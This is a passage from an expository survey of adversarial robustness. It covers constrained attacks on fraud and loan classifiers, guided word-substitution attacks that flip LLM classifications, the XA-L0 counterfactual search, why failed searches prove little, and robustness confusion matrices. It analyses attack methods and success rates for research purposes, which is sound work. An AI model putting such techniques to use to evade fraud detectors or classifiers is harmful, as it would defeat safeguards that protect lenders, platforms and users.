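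Part of that success may come from the decoder's reconstruction errors, since a classifier might misclassify a reconstructed image even with an unaltered code. The fairest baseline is therefore the classifier's accuracy on images reconstructed from unaltered codes.

### Credit and fraud data

In tabular data, the cheapest change that flips a prediction is often an ordinary one. Kireev and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on IEEE-CIS, a set of about 590,000 online card transactions, and let a simulated fraudster change only the device type, the email domain and the type of payment card. Averaged over the three classifiers, the fraudster could flip 45% of the correct predictions with a budget of $10, 57% with $30, and 68% with an unlimited budget. Changing the type of card cost more than $10, so the fraudster must have achieved the 45% by changing only the device type and the email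 domain.

Success rates varied widely around the average. The changes could flip the prediction for nearly every transaction with TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The success rate against logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that classifier was only 62% accurate before any changes.

Requiring attacks to at least break even can greatly reduce their success rate. In a second dataset, the task was to detect automated Twitter accounts, and the attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets. With a budget of $1,000, 80% of the attacks succeeded, but only 22% did when each attack had to earn at least as much as it cost.

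Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, reached a very different result on the same card data. They let each numerical feature move by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, and compared three ways of handling the rules that valid rows must obey:

- Search without regard to the rules, then discard the invalid rows.
- Repair the row after every step of the search.
- Repair the row after every step, and also freeze the fields that a fraudster cannot control.

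On the card transactions, these averaged 0, 94 and 4 valid flips against a neural network. Zeng and colleagues infer that the network relied mainly on features the fraudster could not change.

Their budget, which limits the change to each entry to 0.1, suggests a further explanation. The data store a card's type as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the actual type, so the search can lower the 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0, which always restores the original type. The same applies to every category stored this way. The search region therefore excludes the kind of change that worked so well for Kireev's fraudster, and the 4 flips are weak evidence of what happens when someone uses a different device.

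The loan data in the same benchmark show how a weak search can make a classifier look safe. One rule there ties the monthly instalment to the size of the loan:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where L is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month must have an instalment of about $332. A search that ignores the rule will usually change the instalment on its own and produce an impossible loan. Discarding such rows afterwards left 3.7 valid flips on average. When the search recalculated the instalment after every step, it found 2,071. Freezing the fields that a borrower can't control raised the number to 2,832, probably because a frozen field can't break a rule.

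The rules did not protect this classifier. Zeng and colleagues measured how well it ranked bad loans above good ones, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.20, the share of bad loans, for a random one. The classifier scored 0.308 on unchanged data and 0.105 under attack, well below chance. The score under attack was the same whether the search ignored the rules, followed them, or also kept the frozen fields unchanged.

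Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, found something similar for rules that a program learns from the data. Earlier research had reported that attacks that obeyed such rules succeeded at most 60% of the time, and had concluded that the rules make classifiers more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% under the same type of rule with a search better suited to tables, which suggests that the earlier classifiers had seemed robust mostly because the attacks were weak.

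Newer models still have this problem. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL are trained on many synthetic tables, and then classify rows of a new table using labelled examples from it, without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compared them with older methods under an attack that obeys the rules of each dataset. The older methods included XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and STG, a neural network that learns which features to leave out. The table shows accuracy on the class the attacker wants to disguise, before and after the attack.

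| Classifier | Credit applications | Phishing addresses | Survival in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

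The foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost, and STG kept the most accuracy on all three datasets. On the credit data, rows altered to fool a different neural network reduced TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, slightly lower than the direct attack did, so keeping a model secret would not have helped much.

Accuracy on unchanged data is a poor predictor of accuracy under structured changes. Simonetto and colleagues trained five neural networks to detect traffic from hijacked computers, and all five scored between 95% and 98% on unchanged data. Under attack, three stayed above 94%, one fell to 41% and one fell to 0%. But on a dataset of malicious software with 24,222 features, all five kept at least 93% accuracy under attack, so large drops in accuracy under structured changes are common on tabular data but not inevitable.

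A crude defence is to ignore every feature that an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues found that this barely reduced accuracy in detecting Twitter bots, from 77.5% to 77.3%. For home loans, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The defence preserves accuracy only when the remaining features carry most of the information.

### Word substitutions in text

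Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned for each classification task. Their method deletes each word in turn to measure how much the prediction depends on it. It then replaces words, starting with the most influential, until the prediction changes. For each word, it tries up to 50 close synonyms that are the same part of speech and keep the sentence's estimated meaning similar enough.

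The attack reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB film reviews, which are either positive or negative. The IMDB result is more convincing because the attack changed only 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a typical review, and the altered reviews averaged 0.86 on an automatic similarity score that reaches 1 for identical meaning. For the news items, the attack changed 22% of the words and the similarity averaged only 0.57, so some of those items may have changed meaning.

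*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) tested an attack on two newer language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which classified the texts from written instructions without training for the task. The attack could replace at most five words. After each substitution, it prompted the model to state its confidence, and it kept the substitutions that lowered that confidence. For comparison, another method replaced words without this feedback.

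| Model and task | Unchanged | Unguided substitution | Worst found with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film-review sentiment | 90.6% | 88.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 61.6% | 61.2% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B, film-review sentiment | 87.9% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 66.0% | not reported | 40.8% |

Unguided changes had little effect, while guided ones lowered performance by 16 to 25 percentage points. Larger models show the same contrast when an attacker may rewrite the whole text. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found in *From Insight to Exploit* that unguided edits changed at most about 1% of the correct labels given by GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, whereas rewrites tailored to each text changed 25% to 100%.

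The newer models are clearly still vulnerable to guided substitution. BERT lost more than 75 points on both tasks above, but we can't tell from these figures how much the weakness has changed since then, because the two tests differ too much. The attack on BERT had no fixed limit on the number of words it could change, and it could read the model's exact probabilities. The attack on the newer models could change at most five words and had to rely on a stated level of confidence. Allowing more substitutions, or more synonyms for each word, made the newer attack more successful, especially on the longer news items. On news topics, the newer models also started some 30 points below BERT. Llama-3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, so today's strongest models may do better.

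Some of the flips are also open to dispute. In one review, the attack changed "a refreshingly serious look" to "a blithely serious heed", and Llama-3-8B's prediction changed from positive to negative. The new phrase is barely English and drops "refreshingly", which carried most of the praise. A reader who saw only the altered review might also be unsure whether it was positive.

The sentiment tasks have only two classes, so a flipped review can only move to the other class. A news item can move to any of three other topics. As with the rotated images, Jin and colleagues and Formento and colleagues report accuracy, not which topics the altered items moved to.

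### Does robustness to noise carry over?

Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel, with a method from Mądry and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network had kept more than 89% accuracy against such changes, but a similar network did worse against rotations and shifts than one with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Training | Unchanged images | One random change | Worst of 775 changes |
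|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | against pixel noise | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | against pixel noise | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

Almost all of the noise-trained network's extra loss of accuracy on MNIST came from shifts. When only shifts were allowed, its worst-case accuracy was 34%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. With only rotations, the two were nearly equal, at 72% and 71%. On CIFAR-10, training against noise raised worst-case accuracy by 3 points but lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by 12. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel noise with rotations and shifts, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that the two kinds of change exploit different weaknesses.

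Other image experiments gave similar results. Gilmer and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained with noise to 0% by changing the background. Swain and colleagues found that changing images' latent codes in an autoencoder lowered the accuracy of classifiers built to resist norm-bounded attacks.

Robustness carries over better in tabular data. Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network on examples from their norm-bounded attack, then tested it with the search that obeyed the rules and left the frozen fields unchanged. The network's ranking score on the loan data rose from 0.105 to 0.316, about the same as the undefended network's score on unchanged data. The gains were smaller on the card transactions, from 0.412 to 0.453, and on simulated card payments, from 0.501 to 0.577. Simonetto and colleagues found that after adversarial training with added synthetic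 data, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules and to attacks that obeyed them rose together, but only for three of their five network designs.

The geometry of the regions may explain the difference. In these tabular tests, the rules mostly remove points from a norm ball, and a classifier that is robust across the whole ball must also be robust on the points that remain. A rotated or shifted image usually lies far outside the ball used in training, so the network was never trained to classify it correctly.

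On this view, a table should lose its advantage once the structured changes leave the ball, as a change of category does. Kireev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training directly on changes measured by their cost in money. Their defence held as long as the attacker spent no more than the training had assumed, but a classifier trained for a $10 budget remained profitable to attack with $1,000. The way the budget was set also mattered, since some home-loan classifiers trained with one fixed budget for everyone became more profitable targets for an attacker who spent more on larger loans.

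## How does one find which classes are reachable within a budget?

When a region contains only a few inputs, a researcher can try them all. Engstrom and colleagues ran their classifiers on all 775 rotated and shifted versions of each image, and a list of the predictions would have given every class reachable among those versions. Most regions are far too large for this. A search that stops at the first changed prediction finds only one other class, so Kuriabov and colleagues run a separate search for each class. Starting from a handwritten 4, they look for a small edit that the classifier labels 9, then for one that it labels 7, and so on for the other digits.

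### The search for one target class

Each search adjusts the input step by step to reduce the sum of three terms. One measures how far the classifier is from predicting the target class, and the other two measure how much the input has changed.

The first term is a hinge loss. The classifier gives every class a probability, and the hinge loss is the gap between the target and its strongest rival:

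hinge = max(0, highest probability of any other class − probability of the target).

Suppose the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.70 of being a 4 and 0.20 of being a 9. With 9 as the target, the hinge loss is the difference, 0.50. An edit that changes these probabilities to 0.48 and 0.42 reduces the loss to 0.06. Once the 9 is at least as probable as the 4, the loss is zero and no longer affects the search. An optional margin, such as 0.1, requires the target's probability to be higher by that amount, so that the edited image doesn't end up on the decision boundary.

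The second term is the squared distance, the sum of the squared changes to all the features. Minimizing it on its own spreads the change across many features. Suppose a score must rise by 1, and increasing any of ten features raises the score by the same amount. Changing one feature by 1 gives a squared distance of 1, while changing all ten by 0.1 gives only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The edit with the smallest squared distance therefore changes every feature slightly, which makes it hard for a person to interpret.

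### The XA-L0 penalty

The third term is the "explainability-aware" XA-L0 penalty. L0 counts the changed features, but takes no account of whether they belong together. XA-L0 instead adds up a charge for every pair of features that change:

XA-L0 = the sum, over all pairs i ≠ j, of Wᵢⱼ × σ(|Δᵢ|) × σ(|Δⱼ|).

Here Δᵢ is the change to feature i, and Wᵢⱼ is high for unrelated features and low for related ones. The function σ acts as a soft switch that turns the size of a change into a number between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (changed):

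σ(u) = 2 / (1 + e^(−ξu)) − 1.

Kuriabov and colleagues set ξ to 10, so a change of 0.01 counts as 0.05, a change of 0.1 as 0.46, and a change of 0.5 as 0.99. A true count would jump from 0 to 1 and give the search no slope to follow.

For tables, the simplest choice of W uses correlations. W for a pair of features is 1 minus the ratio of the pair's absolute correlation to the largest absolute correlation in the data. Suppose the largest is 0.8, between income and credit limit, and the correlation between income and age is 0.2. Then W is 1 − 0.8/0.8 = 0 for income and credit limit, and 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 for income and age. Changing income and credit limit by one standard deviation each uses 2 units of the budget, which is the squared distance. Changing income and age by the same amounts uses about 3.5, because the pair is counted twice, once in each order, and adds 0.75 each time.

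Another choice is to let an algorithm sort the features into communities of related features, with a low W inside a community and a high W between communities. For images, W depends on the distance D between two pixels:

W = 1 − e^(−D²/(2ζ²)).

Kuriabov and colleagues use ζ = 2, which makes W 0.12 for neighbouring pixels, 0.39 for pixels two apart and almost 1 for pixels eight apart.

A feature that changes alone has no other changed feature to pair with, so its XA-L0 penalty is zero however far it moves, and only the squared distance limits it. The penalty also doesn't depend on the direction of change, so raising income while cutting the credit limit incurs the same low penalty as raising both, although the first combination is much less common.

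### Which edits fit a budget of 120

In their digit experiments, Kuriabov and colleagues define the cost of a change as the XA-L0 penalty plus the squared distance. The smallest budget they report is 120. The figures below show what this budget allows if pixel values run from 0 to 1, ζ is 2, ξ is 10, and we count each pair of pixels in both orders. In every row but the last, each changed pixel moves by its full range.

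| Change to a 28 × 28 digit | Pixels changed | XA-L0 penalty | Squared distance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten widely scattered pixels | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Eleven widely scattered pixels | 11 | 110 | 11 | 121 |
| Solid block, 4 × 4 | 16 | 103 | 16 | 119 |
| Stroke, 2 × 10 | 20 | 241 | 20 | 261 |
| The upright bar moves by one pixel | 40 | 1,355 | 40 | 1,395 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 784 | about 127,500 | 8 | about 127,500 |

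A budget of 120 allows a solid block of 16 pixels but only ten scattered pixels, so the penalty favours compact edits. It favours strokes much less. The two ends of a 2 × 10 stroke are far enough apart to count as unrelated, and the stroke's penalty is more than twice the budget. The longest stroke of that width within the budget is seven pixels long, with a penalty of about 107.

Moving the upright bar by one pixel requires a budget of 1,395, almost twice the largest in the experiments (700), even though the digit is still plainly a 1. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changed pixels, so an edit that changes many pixels soon needs a large budget. To fit a budget of 120, an even change to all 784 pixels must stay below about 0.003, which is less than one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image. The region therefore excludes nearly all of the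 faint, spread-out noise that fills an L∞ ball, along with most shifts and rotations.

These totals depend on how pairs are counted. If each pair counts only once, the total for the 4 × 4 block is about 67, and 15 scattered pixels fit within the budget instead of ten. Compact edits still have lower totals than scattered edits of the same size.

### A version that favours edges

For photographs, Kuriabov and colleagues use a different penalty that makes changes cheap near the edges of objects. Their reason is that people notice edges, and that altering an edge is more likely to change an object's shape. A neural network first estimates the probability M that each pixel of the original lies on an edge. The weight of each pixel then comes from M and from the distance D to the nearest detected edge:

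- closeness = a + (1 − a) × e^(−D²/(2s²))
- preference = (1 − κ + κM) × closeness
- weight = ε + (1 − ε) × (1 − preference)

The constant a is the lowest possible closeness, s controls how quickly closeness falls with distance, κ sets how much the edge probability matters, and ε keeps every weight above zero. Suppose a = 0.1, s = 2, κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. A pixel that is certainly on an edge has a weight of 0.01, while one that is six pixels from any edge and has an M of 0 has a weight of about 0.95, so changing it uses about 95 times as much of the budget.

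The penalty is the sum of each pixel's weight times σ(|Δ|). Unlike the original XA-L0 penalty, it has no terms for pairs of pixels. Fifty changed pixels scattered along the edges of a photograph add the same penalty as fifty in one short stretch of edge, if their weights and changes are equal. The edits can therefore form a connected patch, but they don't have to.

### From a search to a cutoff cost

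The search starts at the original input and keeps the classifier fixed. It lowers the total using Adam, a standard optimisation method that follows the gradient. Following the gradient requires a classifier whose output varies smoothly with the input, so for decision trees and similar models, Kuriabov and colleagues search using a substitute network and check the result on the original model.

The Adam optimizer tends to leave tiny changes in many features, so a clipping step resets those features to their original values. For tabular data, clipping removes changes of up to 0.05 standard deviations. For images, Kuriabov and colleagues try thresholds from 1 to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale and keep the largest one that preserves the target prediction.

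The search does not take a budget as an input. Instead, it minimises

hinge + λ × (XA-L0 + squared distance),

where λ is a penalty weight. A small λ lets the search make large changes to reach the target, and a large λ keeps it close to the original. Kuriabov and colleagues run the search with a range of weights and record the cost and the prediction each time. The lowest cost among the successful runs is the cutoff cost for that input and that class, and the class counts as reachable at any budget from the cutoff upwards. An invented example for a handwritten 4 with 9 as the target might look like this:

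| Penalty weight λ | Cost of the edited image | Classified as 9? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 640 | yes |
| 0.0001 | 310 | yes |
| 0.001 | 140 | yes |
| 0.01 | 15 | no |

The cutoff for class 9 is 140, so it counts as unreachable at a budget of 120 and reachable at 350. The same set of searches can be used to determine which classes are reachable at any budget.

If the search were perfect, every successful run would have the same cost. A successful run has a hinge loss of zero, so only a lower cost can reduce the total further, and the best result is the lowest-cost image classified as 9, whatever the value of λ. The spread from 140 to 640 would therefore mean that at least two of the runs missed the best solution. Carlini and Wagner saw a similar pattern in their search, where the weight multiplies the class term instead. High weights always produced the target class, but with larger changes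 than necessary.

If no run succeeds, Kuriabov and colleagues set the cutoff above every cost they recorded, so the class counts as unreachable. If every run succeeds, they set the cutoff below the smallest budget, apparently assuming that a class reached even under the heaviest penalty must have a low cost. This second rule can make a class look easier to reach than it is. Without the last row of the example, every run would have succeeded and 9 would count as reachable at a budget of 120, although the lowest cost of any image found is 140. The range of weights must therefore extend far enough for some runs to fail.

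### Tests on tables and photographs

Kuriabov and colleagues first tested the search as a way to correct mistakes. They trained a small neural network on each of seven tabular datasets, then searched for edits that would make the network predict the true class for test rows it had misclassified. The table below gives the average number of features changed, for edits of medium Euclidean length. The last column shows a sweep over different weights for sparsity and distance, modelled on an earlier method by Dandl and others.

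| Dataset | Features | XA-L0 with correlations | XA-L0 with communities | Plain L0 and distance | Distance only | Dandl-style sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 16.7 | 28.2 | 12.0 |
| Iris | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Digits (8 × 8 pixels) | 64 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 55.3 | 4.1 |
| Red wine quality | 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 5.9 |
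| Phoneme | 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| COIL2000 insurance | 85 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 31.6 | 80.7 | 24.3 |

The distance-only search changed nearly every feature, as expected from the earlier arithmetic. On the small digits, it altered 55.3 of the 64 pixels, while XA-L0 with correlations altered 2.7. XA-L0 with correlations needed the fewest changes on five of the seven datasets, but its lead over the Dandl-style sweep was often small, and on the phoneme data the sweep needed fewer.

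Kuriabov and colleagues also scored how closely related the changed features were, and XA-L0 did well on this too. This is weaker evidence, because the score uses the same matrix W as the objective that the XA-L0 search minimises. The count of changed features is a more independent measure, but neither measure tests whether people find the edits easier to understand.

In one example from the insurance data, the classifier gave a customer a 0.430 probability of buying a policy, and the search raised it to 0.500, the decision boundary, with three edits. The largest edit changed an indicator of relationship status, and the other two changed a brand-related insurance attribute and the contribution to a trailer policy. The Dandl-style sweep needed eight edits to reach the same probability.

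Three edits are easier to read than eight. However, the algorithm had sorted the 85 features into nine communities, and each of the three edits fell in a different one. The example therefore illustrates a short explanation but doesn't show related features changing together. The method also treats every feature as continuous, and Kuriabov and colleagues leave categorical data to future work.

The paper shows corrections for five misclassified MNIST digits. The changed pixels lie mostly on or near the strokes, and a higher weight on XA-L0 leaves fewer of them. The paper also tests the edge-based penalty on 50 misclassified photographs from Flowers-102, a collection of flowers in 102 classes, and compares it with CEM, which searches pixel by pixel without regard to edges, and SEDC, which replaces whole segments of the picture. The edge-based search changed fewer pixels than either method. Its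 edits had about the same Euclidean length as CEM's and were shorter than SEDC's. They also lay closer to edges, but this mainly confirms that the optimisation worked, since the penalty rewards edits near edges.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

For the applicant the lender's classifier refused, the smallest change that would have won approval, measured by Euclidean length, was $400 more income and $800 less debt. The lender could give the applicant these figures as a counterfactual explanation, which is an understandable edit to the input that would have changed the decision. Using the same edit to falsify the application would be closer to an attack.

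Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as a way to tell people why a program had decided against them. Their search minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the classifier's output for the edited input, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. They raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. Apart from the exact terms, this has the same form as the search for an adversarial example, which they called "a counterfactual by a different name".

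They did object to the distances that attacks usually use, because these favour small changes to many features, whereas an explanation should name only a few. Their own distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a value and the median, and adds up the results. If this deviation is $10,000 for income and 1 for the number of open loans, a $5,000 rise in income adds 0.5 to the distance and paying off a loan adds 1.

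A search for input changes that produce a chosen prediction can return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues took a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-test score, and looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they used ordinary squared distance, the answer for one student included changing race from 0 to 0.3, although the data allow only 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the impossible values appeared in the grade average instead, with one student needing −1.6 and another 8.4.

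Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of search give identical answers. For a linear score with weights w, the shortest change that closes a shortfall of m is

δ = (m / ‖w‖²) × w.

With suitable settings, the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues and two standard attacks all produce this change. In the lender's case, the weights are 1 for income and −2 for debt, so ‖w‖² is 5. The applicant's score is 2 short, so the formula gives 2/5 × (1, −2) = (0.4, −0.8), in thousands of dollars. The bank would advise the applicant to earn $400 more and owe $800 less, and an attacker would misreport income and debt by the same amounts.

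Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared counterfactual and attack methods on data about incomes and about defendants awaiting bail decisions. They ranked the features by how much each method changed them. When both methods followed gradients, or both searched a generator's code, the average rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. When one method followed gradients and the other searched a generator's code, the average fell as low as 0.63. In these tests, the search technique affected the rankings more than whether the purpose was to explain or to attack. The comparison favours agreement, because it used the same distance for both purposes and let every feature change, including those that no applicant could alter.

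Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ formally. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard them as formally equivalent. They argue that an edit to income explains something because income means something to people, whereas a list of altered pixel values has no such meaning. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two can't be the same thing, using the example of a classifier that is right about every input that has a true class. One could still find a counterfactual for an image of a 3 by looking for the nearest image that the classifier labels 9. But that image would really show a 9, so it would not be an adversarial example, and none could exist for this classifier because it is never fooled.

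According to Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must be the closest input with a different prediction, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Closeness matters for explanations because a more distant edit may include irrelevant changes. If a woman whose application was refused sees an approved version with a higher salary and "male" in place of "female", she may conclude that her sex counted against her, even if the higher salary alone would have been enough for approval.

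The inputs that make a class reachable match neither definition exactly:

| | How close must it be? | Must the classifier be wrong about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The closest input with a different prediction | No |
| Adversarial example | Within a chosen limit | Yes |
| Input that makes another class reachable | Within the budget | No |

Kuriabov and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from counterfactual explanations by intent and structure. Attacks usually aim for changes that are hard to notice, while explanations aim for changes that make sense. The distinction is less clear now that attack methods also use structure. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) added a penalty that concentrates an attack's changes in groups of pixels, partly to make them easier to interpret. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) groups neighbouring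 pixels and colour channels under a smoothed version of L0, and also presents the resulting attacks as counterfactual explanations.

### Why a failed search does not settle the matter

A successful search is easy to check by running the classifier on the edited input and confirming that it predicts the target class and that the edit is within the budget. If the search fails, there is no similar way to confirm that the class is unreachable, because the search may have missed a suitable input.

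The hinge loss is one possible cause. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions for reaching a target class on MNIST, including the hinge on probabilities that Kuriabov and colleagues use. Searches with that hinge reached a randomly chosen target class for 44% to 74% of images, depending on how they kept pixel values within their range. They reached each image's hardest target class for only 18% to 53%. Searches with a hinge on the network's raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, succeeded every time. The network was the same and no budget limited the changes, so the search caused all the failures.

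The likely reason is that a confident network gives the other classes probabilities near zero, and a small edit barely alters them. For another loss based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one in a million near the original image, compared with one-half at the nearest adversarial example. Because the loss is nearly flat where the search starts, its slope gives little indication of which direction to take.

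Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six ways in which a gradient search can miss an input that exists:

- Part of the classifier has no usable gradient.
- Randomness in the classifier makes the gradient misleading.
- The program returns the last input it tried, even if an earlier one had succeeded.
- The search takes too few steps, or steps of the wrong size.
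- The search runs on a substitute model, and its result does not work on the real one.
- The search gets stuck in a flat or otherwise poor region.

The third is a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the four most widely used attack libraries. To detect the last, they recommend running the search with no budget. The allowed region then includes real images of every class, so a solution exists and any failure must come from the search.

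The same reasoning applies to the sweep over penalty weights, where a very small λ comes close to having no budget. If a run with that λ fails to turn a 4 into a 9, the most likely reason is a poor search, since the classifier does label other images 9. Yet the rule for failed runs records the class as unreachable at every budget. Restarting the search from several random points would reach the class in some of these cases. Wachter and colleagues do this because they expect the search to get stuck.

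Even a search that succeeds may overstate the smallest budget at which a class becomes reachable. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers, using norms to measure the changes. Each implementation got a score that reaches 100% if it always matches the smallest change found by any of them. None reached 100% across the models. One attack scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in another library, where a different default setting made it restart five times and use up its allowance of queries to the classifier. A single setting can therefore make a reachable class look unreachable at a given budget.

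Showing that a class is unreachable requires either a proof or a check of every allowed input. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) use exhaustive checks on tabular data to find people whom a classifier will refuse whatever they change. Their method lists every combination of features a person can reach and runs the classifier on each. In their simplest example, a lender knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both answers can change from no to yes but never back. A first-time applicant under 60 can reach all four combinations. A repeat applicant aged 60 or older can't change either answer, so if the classifier refuses that combination, a single check proves that approval is unreachable.

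Kothari and colleagues allow three answers: yes, if the method finds an approved combination; no, if it has checked them all; and no verdict, if it has checked only some. Checking every combination is practical when the features take few values and the rules are strict. In a 28 × 28 image, there are more than 10²² ways to choose just ten pixels to change, even before choosing their new values. Without a proof, a failed search on such an image can support only "no verdict".

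## How are class-to-class moves summarised?

Running a separate search for each class gives a list of reachable classes for every input. A test set of 10,000 digits produces 10,000 such lists, so researchers condense them into a table or a score. Every summary loses some information, and the choice of summary can change which of two classifiers looks more robust.

### The tolerance-region confusion matrix

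An ordinary confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. It counts every input once, in the column of the class that the classifier predicts. Kuriabov and colleagues keep this layout but count an input in the column of every class it can reach. The entries of their tolerance-region confusion matrix (TOR-CM) are

Cᵢⱼ = the number of inputs of true class i from which class j is reachable.

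Dividing an entry by the number of inputs in class i turns the count into a share.

Kuriabov and colleagues illustrate the table with four classes of points on a plane. The classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearest centre. Changes are measured by their Euclidean length, with a budget of 0.30. If two of the centres were at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the boundary between them would be at x = 0.5. A point at (0.3, 0) could then reach the other class because it would be 0.2 from the boundary, but a point at (0.1, 0) would be too far away, at 0.4. Checking many points of class 0 in this way gave the second row below.

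| Points of true class 0 | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confusion matrix | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TOR-CM, budget 0.30 | 100% | 74% | 14% | 0% |

The classifier gets every unchanged point right, so the ordinary matrix doesn't show that most of class 0 lies close to class 1. Moves in the opposite direction are slightly less common and are possible from 66% of the points in class 1. The two figures differ because each depends on how many points of the starting class lie near the boundary. Class 3 is reachable from 29% of the points in class 1 but from none in class 0.

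The TOR-CM row adds up to 188% because a point that can reach several classes counts in several columns. The total is the average number of classes a point can reach, in this case the correct class and an average of 0.88 wrong ones.

Like the reachable sets, the entries can grow but never shrink as the budget increases. In an ordinary confusion matrix, by contrast, each row adds up to 100%, so one entry can grow only if another shrinks. The two tables are identical when the budget is zero, because the tolerance region then contains only the original input.

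### The scores γa and γv

Kuriabov and colleagues condense the table into two scores. For N inputs and K classes, they are

γa = (sum of the diagonal entries) / N

γv = (sum of all the other entries) / (K × N).

If every class has the same number of inputs, γa is the average of the diagonal shares. The paper calls it "robust accuracy", but it measures something else. Robust accuracy requires the classifier to be right at every point of the tolerance region, whereas an input counts towards γa if the classifier is right at any point of it. Five invented inputs, all of true class 0 in a three-class task, show the difference:

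| Input | Original prediction | Reachable classes | Counts towards γa? | Counts towards robust accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| B | 0 | 0, 1 | yes | no |
| C | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | yes | no |
| D | 1 | 0, 1 | yes | no |
| E | 1 | 1 | no | no |

Ordinary accuracy is 60%, γa is 80% and robust accuracy is 20%. Input D counts towards γa because some allowed edit would correct the classifier's mistake. γa is therefore the classifier's best-case accuracy, where someone chooses every edit to make its predictions correct. As the budget grows, γa can only rise and robust accuracy can only fall.

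The TOR-CM doesn't contain robust accuracy, but each row sets limits on it for one class. In the four-class example, 74% of class 0 points can reach class 1 and 14% can reach class 2. If the points that can reach class 2 can all reach class 1 as well, 26% of points are safe. If the two groups don't overlap, 88% can reach a wrong class and 12% are safe. Robust accuracy for class 0 is therefore between 12% and 26%, while γa is 100%. If the search missed some reachable classes, the upper limit would still hold, but the lower one might not.

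The second score, γv, measures vulnerability. It is the average number of wrong classes reachable per input, divided by K. Inputs B, D and E can each reach one wrong class and C can reach two, for a total of five across the five inputs. The average is 1, so γv is 1/3.

With K classes, an input can reach at most K − 1 wrong ones, so γv can't exceed (K − 1)/K. This maximum is 0.5 for two classes, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. A γv of 0.45 is 90% of the worst possible value in a two-class task but only 50% in a ten-class task, so comparing tasks requires first dividing each γv by its maximum.

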